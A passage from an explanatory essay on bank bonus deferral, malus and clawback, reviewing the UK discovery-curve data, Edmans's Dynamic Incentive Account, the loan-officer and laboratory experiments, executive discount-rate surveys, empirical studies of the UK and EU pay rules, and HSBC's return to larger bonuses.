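Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that shareholders always write the cheapest contract that gets them what they want. The Financial Stability Forum found that, before the crisis, bankers normally forfeited deferred shares only by leaving the firm. A bank in the model would also make deferred pay depend on what it learned during the wait. If real boards fail to do this, requiring malus could be useful. Hoffmann and colleagues also accept that a board may be unable to commit to a long contract. In that case, a rule that binds the board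 could make some levels of care cheaper, acting as a subsidy instead of a tax.

### How quickly banks discover bad decisions

To choose a waiting period with this model, a regulator would need to know how fast evidence about a decision arrives. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the UK. *CP16/24* (2024), the consultation paper for the recent reform from the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that banks had discovered 70% of "risk events" within four years of the incident and 30% later. *PS21/25* (2025), the PRA's final policy statement, added that fewer than half had emerged within three years. These figures are points on a *discovery curve*, which shows the share of bad outcomes that have come to light by a given time after the decision.

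By these figures, at least a fifth of the events came to light in the fourth year alone, more than the yearly average over the first three. This is a good argument against the three-year wait that some respondents to the consultation had wanted. One of them sent data to the PRA showing that many adverse events at a selected group of firms had emerged within three years.

The discovery curve F(t) can stand in for I(t) if bad outcomes are rare and care reduces their number without changing how long they stay hidden. If *p* is the chance of a bad outcome, the chance of a clean record at date t is 1 − pF(t). When *p* is small, the logarithm of this chance is roughly −pF(t), so its sensitivity to care is proportional to F(t).

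On those conditions, waiting for a fourth year raises the share of events that surface in time by at least 40%, from less than half to 70%. At a δ of 25%, the extra year is worthwhile because it raises the cost of waiting by only 28%. Waiting seven years instead of four would more than double that cost and raise the share by at most another 43%, even if every remaining event surfaced in time. Four years is better than seven for any δ above about 12%.

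This calculation treats the UK figures as accurate, but they are uncertain. The PRA took them from reports that large banks filed between 2018 and 2022. It matched two sets of reports, made assumptions where the data were incomplete, and called the findings "indicative rather than definitive". A banking crisis on the scale of 2008 would have brought many old decisions to light at once, but none occurred in that period.

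A bigger problem is that the figures include only bad decisions that somebody has discovered. Those that never come to light weaken the incentive but do not affect the best date, since no wait would catch them. Those that come to light after the count has ended matter more. Suppose that for every 100 events the PRA counted, another 50 would surface between the fourth year and the seventh. Banks would then have discovered only 47% of the total within four years. If the 30 late events in the original count also surfaced by the seventh year, waiting seven years would be as good as waiting four at a δ of about 25%, instead of 12%.

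Problems may surface many years after the work that caused them. UK regulators lengthened deferral in 2015 partly because of the business cycle, which lasts about five to seven years. A parliamentary commission had recommended deferring a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years. Credit cycles can last from 8 to 30 years. The PRA and FCA also cite payment protection insurance, which banks mis-sold to borrowers on a large scale. Banks faced fines and compensation between 2011 and 2017 for conduct that had been under way at least a decade earlier.

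The 70% figure also overstates how much of a bonus the bank can still cancel when a problem appears. Because the deferred part vests in yearly instalments, the bank can cancel the first one only for problems it finds within a year. If half of the problems surface at an even pace over the first three years, and 70% have surfaced by the fourth, the bank can use malus to cancel an average of about 43% of the deferred award. Under the old seven-year schedule, the average would have been between 66% and 84%. These figures leave out the same person's other unvested awards, which the bank can also cut.

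The PRA decided that missing up to 30% of events was within its "risk tolerance", given the banks' other powers to withhold or recover pay. Another reason to shorten the wait was that the PRA's own research suggested longer deferral had led banks to pay more in salary, which fits the model.

### An account that pays out after departure

Both the model and the bank rules set a date in advance and treat the manager's work as finished. A chief executive, however, keeps making decisions every year, including the last year before retirement. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues designed a contract for this case, the Dynamic Incentive Account, in *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (2012). The firm puts the executive's expected future pay into an escrow account, part in the firm's shares and part in cash. It adjusts the mix as the share price moves and releases the money gradually.

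They explain the adjustment with the example of a chief executive who is paid $10 million. The executive could give up a week's holiday, worth 6% of pay or $600,000, to work on a project that would raise the firm's value by 10%. If the account holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, the project would also bring the executive $600,000, which is just enough. If the share price then halves, the shares are worth $3 million and the whole account $7 million, so the holiday is worth $420,000 but the project only $300,000. The firm restores the incentive by using $1.2 million of the account's cash to buy more shares, which brings the holding to $4.2 million. The executive gets no free shares as a reward for the fall. If the price rises instead, the account can sell shares to reduce the executive's risk, but the proceeds stay in the account in case the gains later reverse.

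Gradual release gives the executive a steady income and keeps enough shares in the account to encourage effort in later years. It also stops the executive from pushing up the share price and cashing out. Edmans and colleagues count as manipulation anything that raises this year's return at the expense of a later one, such as hiding an expense, cancelling a worthwhile investment or making subprime loans. Harm from the executive's last year of work can appear after retirement, so part of the account has to stay closed after the executive leaves. If such harm can stay hidden for at most M years, the account pays out in full only M years after retirement. If M were ten years, the time the problems with payment protection insurance took to surface, an executive who retired in 2030 would receive the last of the money in 2040.

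The stake can shrink over that time, because hiding harm for longer usually wastes more of the firm's value and so gains the executive less. Suppose each extra year of hiding cuts the immediate gain by 20%, and the executive values next year's wellbeing at 95% of this year's. The necessary stake in the firm's returns, measured by their effect on the executive's remaining lifetime wellbeing, is then 84% of its pre-retirement level in the first year after retirement, 71% in the second and 60% in the third. If each extra year of hiding cuts the gain by a smaller percentage than the executive discounts the next year's wellbeing, the stake has to grow every year instead, including during the executive's career.

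Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual release to clawback, calling the first "prevention" and the second a "cure". Once an account that releases pay gradually is running, the board has no decision to make and nobody has to recover money from a former employee. Executives also need money to live on, so Edmans and colleagues do not conclude that longer waits are always better. A similar gradual release already happens in practice. When Stanley O'Neal left as chief executive of Merrill Lynch, his unvested shares continued to vest on their original schedule.

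One weakness of the account as a model for banks is that Edmans and colleagues assume the executive serves a fixed term without resigning or being fired. Like other pay in shares, the account also gives little incentive to a trader who can barely move the share price, and it may not discourage risks that shareholders themselves want.

Edmans and colleagues want a longer wait than Hoffmann and colleagues do because they make a different assumption about what the employee can control. In the one-decision model, the manager can affect how likely failure is but not when it happens, so the bank can stop waiting once the evidence improves too slowly. In the account model, the executive can choose how long the harm stays hidden, so a fixed four-year wait would encourage problems that take five years to appear. The share of past problems that surfaced within four years, 70%, would then be a poor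 guide to the share of future ones that will.

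## What experiments found about delayed and forfeitable pay

Deferring a bonus delays the money and allows later events to cancel it. In a real bank, these changes come together, alongside salaries, promotions and everything else that affects how bankers behave. Experimenters can test each change separately and assign people to pay schemes at random, so that they can trace differences in behavior to the pay. The most realistic experiment tested delay on working loan officers in India. Two Bank of England experiments tested cancellation on students and other volunteers.

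### Indian loan officers and a three-month wait

For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The median officer had ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for unsecured small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad, but the officers saw only what the lender had known at the time. In each one-hour session, an officer judged six applications: four from borrowers who had kept up their payments, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down. In all, the officers made 14,675 decisions.

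Each session used one of three pay schemes. The weak scheme paid a little for good approvals and for rejections, the strong scheme paid more for good approvals but fined officers for defaults, and the volume scheme paid for every approval. A typical session paid about one and a half times the officers' normal hourly wage of 125 rupees. In about half the sessions, officers could see two sections of each file for free and paid 3 rupees for each further section from an allowance they could otherwise keep. The number of sections they read measured how much care they took.

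When officers were paid straight after the session, strong pay made them 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to approve the loans that had defaulted, depending on the statistical controls, and raised the lender's profit on each approved loan by about $150 to $175. Volume pay raised approvals by 8 percentage points.

In other sessions, Cole and colleagues paid the same amounts 90 days later. The table covers the sessions in which reading cost money. It shows payments in rupees and results as differences from the weak scheme with immediate payment.

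| Scheme | Pay if approved loan performs / defaults / officer declines | Sections read, immediate pay | Sections read, delayed pay | Profit per approved loan, immediate pay | Profit per approved loan, delayed pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 / 0 / 10 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 | −$144 |
| Strong | 50 / −100 / 0 | +0.35 | −0.27 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Volume | 20 / 20 / 0 | −0.17 | −0.08 | −$166 | −$55 |

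Officers in these sessions read about four sections of each file. Delaying pay by 90 days cut reading by about 5% under the weak scheme and 14% under the strong one. The 14% figure falls to about 6% after adjusting for differences between officers and between files. With or without this adjustment, officers read no more under the strong scheme with delayed pay than under the weak scheme with same-day pay.

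The delay also seemed to reduce the harm from volume pay, cutting the loss per approved loan from $166 to $55. This evidence is weaker because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The cause is also unclear, since officers did not read significantly more and approved almost as many loans. When Cole and colleagues included the sessions in which reading was free, volume pay did no measurable harm to profit per approved loan.

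There is good reason to expect both effects, though, because a delay makes the pay worth less to the officer but leaves other motives at full strength. Suppose an officer values a rupee in 90 days at 0.7 of a rupee today. Under the strong scheme, suppose a section costs 3 rupees to read and offers a 4% chance of avoiding a 100-rupee fine. If the fine is immediate, that chance is worth 4 rupees and the officer reads the section. If the fine comes 90 days later, the chance is worth only 2.8 rupees and the officer skips it. Under the volume scheme, suppose the officer would give up 15 rupees to avoid approving a doubtful loan. An immediate bonus of 20 rupees is enough to overcome that reluctance, but a delayed one is worth only 14 rupees and is not.

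The officers had motives besides pay. Under volume pay they still rejected about one application in six, although approving everything would have earned them more. Some were also much more careful than others. An officer at the 75th percentile read about 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, a bigger gap than any of the pay schemes produced.

The response to the delay is puzzlingly large. Someone who discounts the future at 25% a year should value a payment in 90 days only about 6% less than one today, which is too little to wipe out the effect of strong pay. The officers may have been very impatient, short of cash or unsure that the money would come. If the payment lost 30% of its value to them every 90 days, a bonus due in four years would be worth almost nothing. If most of the loss came from having to wait at all, deferring a bonus for four years instead of three would reduce its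 value only slightly more. An experiment with only one length of delay cannot distinguish these cases.

The experiment also measured only the downside of delaying pay. The researchers knew how every loan had turned out before the session began, so the extra 90 days revealed nothing new about the loans. In a real deferral, new information might make up for the lost effort.

Officers paid by volume also gave the applications better risk ratings, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. Cole and colleagues put the inflation at up to 0.3 standard deviations in their introduction, but their detailed results show only about 0.15, and almost none after adjusting for differences between officers and between files. If the effect is real, it matters for any scheme that adjusts bonuses for risk in advance, because the person earning the bonus may also estimate the risk.

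### Money the officers could lose

Under the strong scheme, an officer who made enough bad decisions in a session earned no bonus but lost nothing more, however large the fines. To remove this limited liability, Cole and colleagues gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, the most they could lose in a session, and deducted any net fines from it. They compared this to clawback, but it was closer to malus, because the officers settled their fines before they left the session.

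The officers with money to lose read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans, but both differences could easily have been due to chance. Their profit per approved loan was about $50 higher than under the weak scheme, compared with $40 higher for officers without the 200 rupees. Unexpectedly, the one clear difference was that they approved loans other officers had rated as riskier.

Hartmann and Slapničar (2014), in *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, also found that the threat of a loss can increase risk-taking, in their case under a highly variable scheme in which the bonus could be negative. Deferring the bonus had no effect on risk-taking at first, but it changed how people responded in the second period to their first-period gains and losses. People often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain, which might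 explain why these penalties did not simply make them cautious. Neither result is strong enough to show that clawback makes bankers reckless, but together they are a reason not to assume that a bigger threat always reduces risk-taking.

### Cancelling a bonus in the laboratory

Bank of England researchers ran laboratory experiments partly because data on real bankers were limited. In 2023, Harris and colleagues wrote that no study had yet clearly identified how the bonus cap affected individual material risk takers.

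The first experiment in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) tested 173 people. Each participant chose one of six assets to invest a hypothetical inheritance in, then chose again for a hypothetical bank. For the second choice, one group earned a bonus in proportion to the return, with no penalty for losses. Another group had the same bonus up to a cap. A third group faced malus, meaning they received the bonus only if the investment also avoided a loss in the following period. That period was imaginary, so participants did not have to wait for the money.

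People with the proportional bonus took more risk for the bank than they had with their own inheritance. Those facing malus or a cap chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group. But when the bonus also depended on beating a high target, all three groups moved towards high-risk assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

A simple calculation shows how a target can cancel the effect of malus. Suppose a safe asset has a 90% chance of returning 2, a risky one has a 40% chance of returning 6, and the bonus equals the return. The average bonus is 1.8 from the safe asset and 2.4 from the risky one, so the risky asset pays better. If malus requires the asset to succeed twice, the averages fall to 1.62 and 0.96, and the safe asset pays better. But if there is also a target of 5, the safe asset never earns a bonus, so the risky asset pays better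 even with malus.

The participants could also work to find better investments. Each correct answer to a tedious sum revealed another asset, up to a limit of 24. Harris and colleagues measured effort by the number of sums each person attempted:

| Bonus | Mean sums attempted | Median sums attempted | Share who attempted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 9 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 6 | 19.3% |
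| Malus | 10.3 | 9 | 6.8% |

Malus did not measurably reduce effort, but delay did among the loan officers. This is probably because the people facing malus did not have to wait for their pay, although the tasks and participants also differed. If so, banks that defer bonuses lose effort mainly because of the wait, not the threat of cancellation.

A second experiment, reported in *Does bonus cap curb risk taking?* by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, tested the effect of competition on 253 participants. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on how they did relative to their peers. Malus and the bonus cap both reduced risk-taking when people were paid on their own results alone, but reduced it much less when they were competing. Competition works rather like a target, because a safe, modest return is unlikely to win.

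Participants took less risk when the bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss. This condition penalizes bad outcomes, which bonuses for hitting a target or winning a contest do not. Participants may also have been reluctant to let down their teammates.

The weakening of malus matters in practice because banks commonly use performance targets. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, a blog post about the first experiment, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues advised regulators to examine the incentives in the whole pay package as well as check that banks follow the rules. This advice seems sound because the arithmetic behind it does not depend on who the participants were.

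The effects could be larger or smaller among bankers than in these experiments. Participants in the first experiment took home about £19 on average, including £10 for turning up. Jones reported for Reuters that those in the second were university students. A banker with £500,000 at stake might respond much more strongly to malus. But a banker also has years to find ways around a rule and may doubt that the bank will ever enforce it, whereas in the laboratory a failed investment always cancelled the bonus.

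### How steeply executives discount deferred pay

A four-year experiment would be expensive, so the evidence on longer waits comes from surveys. For *Making executive pay work* (2012), the accounting firm PwC and the London School of Economics surveyed 1,106 executives in 43 countries. One question offered a choice between a 75% chance of $37,500 tomorrow and a 75% chance of $90,000 in three years. Another raised the immediate sum to $56,250.

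From executives' answers, PwC estimated that they took 31% off the value of a payment for each year they had to wait, when the interest rate on safe investments was about 5%. At 31%, a bonus of $1 paid in three equal yearly parts is worth 50 cents to the executive. The same bonus was worth 65 cents to executives in Western Europe and 34 cents to those in South and Central America. Executives under 39 took off 45% a year, and those aged 55 to 59 took off 22%. People who worked in finance discounted about as steeply as everyone else.

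These estimates are less precise than they look. Someone indifferent between $37,500 tomorrow and $90,000 in three years discounts by about 25% a year. An executive who takes the $37,500 must discount by more than that, but we can't tell from that choice how much more. Averages of 31% or 45% must depend partly on how PwC extrapolated. The choices were also hypothetical, and PwC advises companies on executive pay.

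For *The Psychology of Incentives 2024* (2024), PwC put the same questions to executives of UK listed companies. The median discount was 18% a year, close to the 20% for Western Europe in 2012, even though deferred bonuses had become much more common in the UK. An 18% discount takes 45% off a single payment after three years, but only 32% off a bonus paid in three yearly parts. PwC's summary, a loss of almost 50% over three years, is close to the single-payment figure and sounds the same as the worldwide result from 2012.

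The discount seems to reflect more than impatience. At the company whose shares had done worst over the previous three years, the median executive discounted future cash by more than 25% a year, compared with less than 15% at the company whose shares had done best. The questions were about cash, so the share price should not have mattered. Executives who had watched earlier awards lose their value may have trusted promises of later pay less.

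The surveys give a rough value for δ, the extra impatience that Hoffmann and colleagues left open in their model. If the bank's discount rate is 5%, the worldwide figure from 2012 implies a δ of about 32%, and the best wait in the simplest version of the model is about three years. The UK figure from 2024 implies a δ of about 15% and a wait of nearly seven years. The model is therefore of limited help in choosing how long the wait should be, because plausible survey answers imply waits across almost the whole range that regulators have considered.

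The discount helps to explain why bankers disliked the old UK rules. Suppose the senior manager with a £1 million bonus discounts by 18% a year and ignores the chance of losing the money. On the day of the award, the whole bonus would be worth about £630,000 to the manager under the old seven-year schedule and about £820,000 under the new four-year schedule.

PwC argued in 2012 that executives value deferred pay so little that it can hardly influence their behavior, and asked why companies did not pay less in a form that executives valued more. That would save money, but companies could no longer threaten to cancel the pay. The threat is more immediate than a four-year deferral suggests. Under the new UK rules, a senior manager with a yearly £1 million bonus has £1.17 million at stake just after each award, and £468,000 of that is due within a year. Even if the manager discounted future pay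 by 18% a year, the whole sum would be worth about £800,000 to them.

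## What happened to pay and risk in banks

Unlike the experimenters, regulators applied the deferral and clawback rules to whole banks at once, so economists have had to study the rules' effects by comparing those banks with firms, countries or employees that the rules did not cover. One comparison found that risk grew more slowly at UK banks than at other UK companies after 2010. Other economists have since questioned whether the pay rules were the reason. Employers have also offset some of the rules by changing other parts of pay.

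### Britain's pay code of 2010

Britain was the first country to regulate bankers' pay after the crisis. Its Remuneration Code of 2010 required large banks to defer part of a material risk taker's bonus for three to five years. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) reports that most banks chose three.

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the code. They measured how much each firm contributed to *systemic risk*, the danger that many firms get into trouble together, and how sensitive each firm was to it. Both measures rose after 2010, but they rose less at banks than at other companies.

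Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. If risk rises by 3 points at other companies and by 2 at banks, the estimated effect of the code is a 1-point reduction. That estimate is correct only if risk would have risen as much at banks as at other companies without the code. After 2010 it might not have, because regulators were also making banks, but not other companies, hold more capital.

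Foreign banks did face new capital rules, so they are a useful second comparison. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deregulating Banker Pay* that Kleymenova and Tuna's result does not hold when UK banks are compared with EU or US banks. The EU comparison proves little, because the EU adopted its own deferral rules in 2010, and if the rules worked equally well in both places, there would be no difference to find. The US comparison counts more against deferral, because American regulators never finished their deferral rule. If deferral had made banks safer, UK banks should have become safer relative to US banks. But the US was tightening other bank regulations at the time, which could have hidden a benefit.

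*Regulation of Executive Compensation* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2016), an earlier version of the study, came closer to testing deferral itself. UK banks deferred more of their bonuses after the code, and there was some evidence that risk fell as they did so. The data covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies from 2006 to 2012, and the risk measures included volatility and leverage (how much a bank relies on borrowed money), according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016). However, a bank that starts deferring more may also be growing cautious in other ways or facing pressure from its supervisor.

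The code was also supposed to tie deferred bonuses more closely to performance. The 2016 version found that banks were holding back more money, but that the amount depended less on performance.

Investors seemed to like the code. Shares in the affected firms rose about 5% more than expected in the three days around its announcement. Kleymenova and Tuna suggest that they rose partly because investors had feared something stricter. The same firms' shares fell about 2% more than expected when the EU proposed its bonus cap.

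After the code, chief executives of UK banks became more likely to leave voluntarily, compared with those of other UK companies and of US banks. The code loses some of its benefit if a bank's best people leave.

### Pay that depends more on risk

The 2009 principles asked banks to pay less to people who took more risk. *How post-crisis regulation has affected bank CEO compensation* (Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues, 2020) found that chief executives at riskier banks afterwards received less variable pay than those at safer ones, especially at investment banks.

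It is less clear that the rules caused the change. *How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation*, a working paper by Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues (2018), used data on 173 banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014. About three-quarters of the banks were in places that had put the principles into effect, and the rest served as the comparison. In the working paper, Cerasi and colleagues concluded that banks covered by the principles had changed their pay more than the others. In the later journal version, they dropped that claim and reported no significant difference between the two groups.

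Boards everywhere may have learned the same lesson from the crisis, or banks outside the rules may have copied banks that were subject to them. If banks copied each other, the principles would have worked, but a comparison between countries could not show it. Variable pay also fell from 54% to 47% of chief executives' total pay after 2011, but many banks were doing badly then and had less to pay out.

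Cerasi and colleagues studied how banks set pay, but did not test whether the new pay made chief executives more careful. A chief executive whose bonus falls when the bank's share price becomes volatile has a reason to avoid volatility, but that reason may not be strong enough to change a lending policy.

### Firms that adopted clawback terms

Many American companies wrote clawback terms into executives' contracts long before the SEC's rule required them. Among industrial companies in one large share index, the number with such terms rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. Researchers can therefore compare companies that had the terms at a given date with similar companies that didn't.

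*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that companies' share prices were less volatile with clawback terms in place. The companies also invested and borrowed more conservatively, which suggests that executives had changed how they ran the business. Shareholders seemed to gain on average, and gained most at companies that had broken rules before, had few opportunities to grow, or spent little on research.

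A company that adopts clawback voluntarily may have already decided to be more careful. Babenko and colleagues tried to address this by matching companies on observable features and using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of clawback from the choice to adopt it. They got the same result each time, which is reassuring, but matching cannot account for a change in the board's attitude that isn't recorded in the data.

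In *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior*, Zhang studied 228 firms, all financial, from 2007 to 2012. Risk fell after firms adopted clawback terms, mostly at banks and brokers. The clawbacks may not have caused the fall, because risk at financial firms was extraordinarily high in 2008 and would have fallen at most of them afterwards with or without clawbacks.

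These results are more favorable to clawback than those from the experiment with Indian loan officers, in which officers who could lose money approved somewhat riskier loans. One reason may be that the officers faced a fine for an ordinary bad loan, while American clawback terms mostly concern misstated accounts. An executive can make a misstatement less likely by running a simpler and steadier business.

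### Capping bonuses and lifting the cap

More researchers have studied the EU's bonus cap than have studied deferral. The cap studies show how hard it is to change a bank's risk through pay, but they cannot show whether deferral works, because a cap has no waiting period.

*Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that the EU bonus cap did not reduce risk at EU banks. In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter describes a sample of 45 large banks and 130 board members, followed for three years before and after the EU decided on the cap. The research compared board members whose pay had to change under the cap with those whose pay did not. Banks made up for the lost bonuses with higher fixed pay.

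Some measures suggested that risk had risen. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018), an earlier version of the study, attributed this to an insurance effect, in which an executive with a high guaranteed income loses less when a gamble fails. But the published version calls its evidence on risk "only suggestive". Koetter nevertheless wants the EU to abolish the bonus cap.

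Chief executive departures also increased after the cap, but mainly at poorly performing banks. If the same was true of the departures that Kleymenova and Tuna found after 2010, the UK may have lost fewer good managers than it seemed.

Britain removed its bonus cap in 2023, which let economists study the effect of lifting the cap as well as imposing it. De Angelis and colleagues compared UK banks with EU banks, which still had the cap, after two announcements: the Chancellor's statement in the third quarter of 2022 that the cap would go, and the regulators' confirmation a year later. They found little sign that *tail risk*, the risk of rare but very large losses, had increased. Neither the price of insurance against a UK bank's default nor estimates of the bank's losses on its worst days rose sharply.

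UK banks' *beta* did rise, by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, or 15–22% of the average. Beta measures how much a share moves with the whole market, so a share with a beta of 1.3 tends to fall 1.3% when the market falls 1%. Leverage also rose. De Angelis and colleagues argue that bigger bonuses encourage market risk in particular, because executives can protect their own wealth against a general fall in the market but not against trouble at their own bank.

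The first rise in beta came more than a year before any bank could pay a bigger bonus. Investors may have anticipated the change, but UK financial markets were also in turmoil when it was first announced. The second rise is easier to attribute to pay. The finding on tail risk is also provisional, because the cap has been gone for only three years and the trader in the earlier insurance example could go nine years out of ten without a loss. De Angelis and colleagues found weak evidence that the cost of insuring against UK banks' default began to increase in early 2025.

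### Higher pay for a longer wait

In theory, banks will respond to strict bonus rules by raising base pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris tested this with regulatory data on material risk takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. Unlike most studies of bank pay, theirs included staff well below the chief executive, with more than 4,000 risk takers reported each year. They could track about 60% of the records from one year to the next.

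Under the bonus cap, most of the banks had shareholder approval to pay bonuses of up to 200% of fixed pay, and about 4% of the risk takers came close to that limit. The following year, these people's fixed pay grew about 5% faster than that of colleagues with somewhat smaller bonuses. Their fixed pay rose by about £22,000 more than their colleagues' and their bonuses by about £23,000 less, although the second figure could be due to chance. Total pay was essentially unchanged.

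Most of the increase came through *role-based allowances*, fixed payments attached to a particular job. When someone changes jobs, a bank can withdraw an allowance more easily than it can cut a salary, but malus and clawback don't apply to either.

Sakalauskaite and Harris then studied deferral. In 2016, UK regulators lengthened the minimum deferral period from three years to seven for the most senior managers and to five for some other senior staff. It stayed at three for everyone else. Because people in the same bank faced different rules, this is a much better comparison than one between banks and other companies.

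After the change, total pay rose about 3% more for people whose bonuses were deferred for longer than for their colleagues. For those who moved to five years, the difference was almost 4%. Sakalauskaite and Harris calculate that, at a discount rate of 4%, the extra wait reduces the value of a deferred bonus by only another 3.5%. (They give this figure for a seven-year schedule, but it matches a schedule of five equal yearly payments.) The deferred bonus was about a quarter of these people's total pay, so a raise of about 1% would have made up for that loss.

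Bankers are probably much less patient than that. The UK executives in PwC's 2024 survey discounted future pay by 18% a year. At that rate, paying a deferred bonus in five yearly parts instead of three cuts its value by another 11%, a loss of nearly 3% of total pay. The increase that banks seem to have given would roughly offset that loss for an impatient banker. Part of it may also have compensated bankers for a greater risk of malus.

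The estimate is fragile, though. Promotions, which the data do not record, could explain some of the increase. When Sakalauskaite and Harris narrowed the sample to people whose records showed a three-year wait in 2014, the increase for those who moved to five years was only about 1% and could easily have been due to chance. The most senior managers had the longest wait, so their pay should have risen the most, but the main analysis found no extra increase for them. Sakalauskaite and Harris attribute this partly to having trimmed the highest pay figures.

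Banks could also reduce the rule's effect by deferring less of each bonus. Before 2016 they had deferred slightly more than the law required. For staff with longer deferral periods, this extra share fell from 4.7% of the bonus in 2015 to 2.2% in 2016, then rose to 3.3% in 2017. For other staff it kept falling, to 2.6% in 2017. By then only the most senior managers still showed a clear difference.

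Even for these managers, the offset was small. Their banks deferred 70% of the average bonus in 2015 and 64% in 2016. Most of the managers with earlier records had been on five-year schedules. If the deferred part vested in equal yearly parts from the first year, the average wait was three years. On the seven-year schedule, it was five. Multiplying the share by the wait gives 2.1 before the change and 3.2 after it, so the managers' exposure to later events rose by about half. The banks paid more and deferred a slightly smaller share, but the rule still achieved most of what regulators intended.

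### Leaving before the loss appears

A banker who expects a position to go bad can also change jobs and have the new employer buy out the unvested bonuses. The old bank then keeps the money it would have paid.

Under the UK rules, the old bank can still order a cut in the replacement award, but it has little financial reason to look for grounds because the money now belongs to a competitor. The new employer has no reason to look either, because someone else bore the loss.

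A theory by Acharya and others, which De Angelis and colleagues discuss, explains why competition for staff makes this worse. When banks compete hard for talent, bankers can move on before the risks in their strategies materialize, and no employer observes them long enough to learn whether their profits came from skill or luck. A bank that defers bonuses for four years learns less about a banker who leaves after two.

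How often this happens is hard to measure. Sakalauskaite and Harris could not follow bankers from one bank to another because their UK pay data did not include names. The rise in voluntary departures after 2010 fits the theory, but it was among chief executives, who are easier to observe than traders and have fewer jobs to move to.

There is better evidence that competition for staff raises pay. De Angelis and colleagues found that total pay for top managers at UK banks rose 18.7% relative to EU banks after the UK lifted its bonus cap. UK bank shares did not gain from the change, and return on equity fell relative to EU banks. They conclude that the cap had been saving banks money by stopping them from outbidding one another. If so, a bank that wants long deferral periods would benefit from a rule that also imposes them on its rivals.

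### Changing the business instead of the accounts

Executives can also respond to a clawback rule by meeting their targets in ways that do not trigger it. Suppose an executive needs another $5 million of profit to earn a bonus. The executive could assume that fewer customers will default, which raises profit on paper. Accountants call such estimates *accruals*, and if this one proves unreasonable, the company may have to correct its accounts and recover the bonus. The executive could instead cancel $5 million of research. This would raise the year's profit by the same amount, but the accounts would be accurate, so the company could not claw back the bonus.

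Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that American companies that adopted clawback terms made less use of accounting adjustments to raise profit and more use of spending cuts. They compared 236 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted the terms, leaving out financial firms. Accounting adjustments that raised profit fell by about 2% of a company's assets, relative to the matched companies. Spending on research, advertising and administration fell by about 2.4% of assets more than the company's sales would predict.

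Chan and colleagues found that the two kinds of manipulation combined did not decrease. The total rose slightly, by an amount that would arise by chance about one time in sixteen. The switch happened mainly at fast-growing companies and at those whose large investors traded in and out quickly, where missing a profit target is especially costly. Profitability and share returns improved at companies that made the switch, but the gains were gone after three years.

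A cut in research spending could also be sensible caution. Babenko and colleagues interpret the conservative investment they found in a way closer to this. The reversal after three years suggests manipulation instead, at least for companies under pressure to meet targets. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023) also favor manipulation as the explanation. They found that companies with clawback terms moved money from research into buildings and equipment and used their capital less efficiently as a result. American accounting rules charge most research against profit immediately but spread the cost of a building over many years, so the move protects this year's bonus.

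The SEC's compulsory rule seems to have had at least one intended effect. *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports that companies responded by improving their accounting to prevent errors, rather than redesigning executives' pay to shield it, as critics had predicted. But the companies in Chan and colleagues' study also had cleaner accounts, so better accounting does not rule out cuts elsewhere.

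Banks do little research to cut, but a bank executive could still raise short-term profit by selling a profitable asset early or leaving compliance jobs unfilled. Deferral is harder to evade in this way than a clawback rule tied to corrected accounts. If a bank pays a bonus only after four years of good results, an executive who cancels useful work in the first year will probably receive less.

### HSBC moves back to bonuses

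If banks raised fixed pay because of the cap, they should lower it once the cap is gone. In October 2026, HSBC confirmed that it would pay a larger share of its bankers' income as bonuses and phase out their role-based allowances (Butcher, 2026, *HSBC's bigger bonuses*). Sakalauskaite and Harris had found that banks used such allowances to get around the cap.

Pay was already shifting from fixed pay to bonuses. Between 2023 and 2025, average fixed pay for material risk takers in HSBC's investment bank fell 7.5% to $584,000, while average bonuses rose 6% to $819,000. Average total pay was about $1.4 million in both years. HSBC can now pay bonuses of up to ten times salary, but the number of its risk takers earning more than €5 million fell in 2025 to its lowest level since 2022.

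More of the average banker's pay can now be cancelled or recovered, but the amount HSBC has to defer has fallen, because the UK also loosened its deferral rules. The average bonus rose from about £585,000 to £620,000. In 2023, a bank had to defer 60% of a £585,000 bonus, or £351,000. It now has to defer 40% of a £620,000 bonus, or £248,000, and for a shorter time.

Top managers across UK banks did better than HSBC's investment bankers. Using data for 2024 and 2025, De Angelis and colleagues found that the managers' variable pay rose 32.1% relative to EU banks and their fixed pay fell 15.4%. In a 2025 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value*, they had reported no change in fixed pay, but they had only the first year's data then. Banks seem to have raised bonuses quickly and cut fixed pay slowly. HSBC's senior bankers will keep their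 full allowances until 2028, more than four years after the cap ended.

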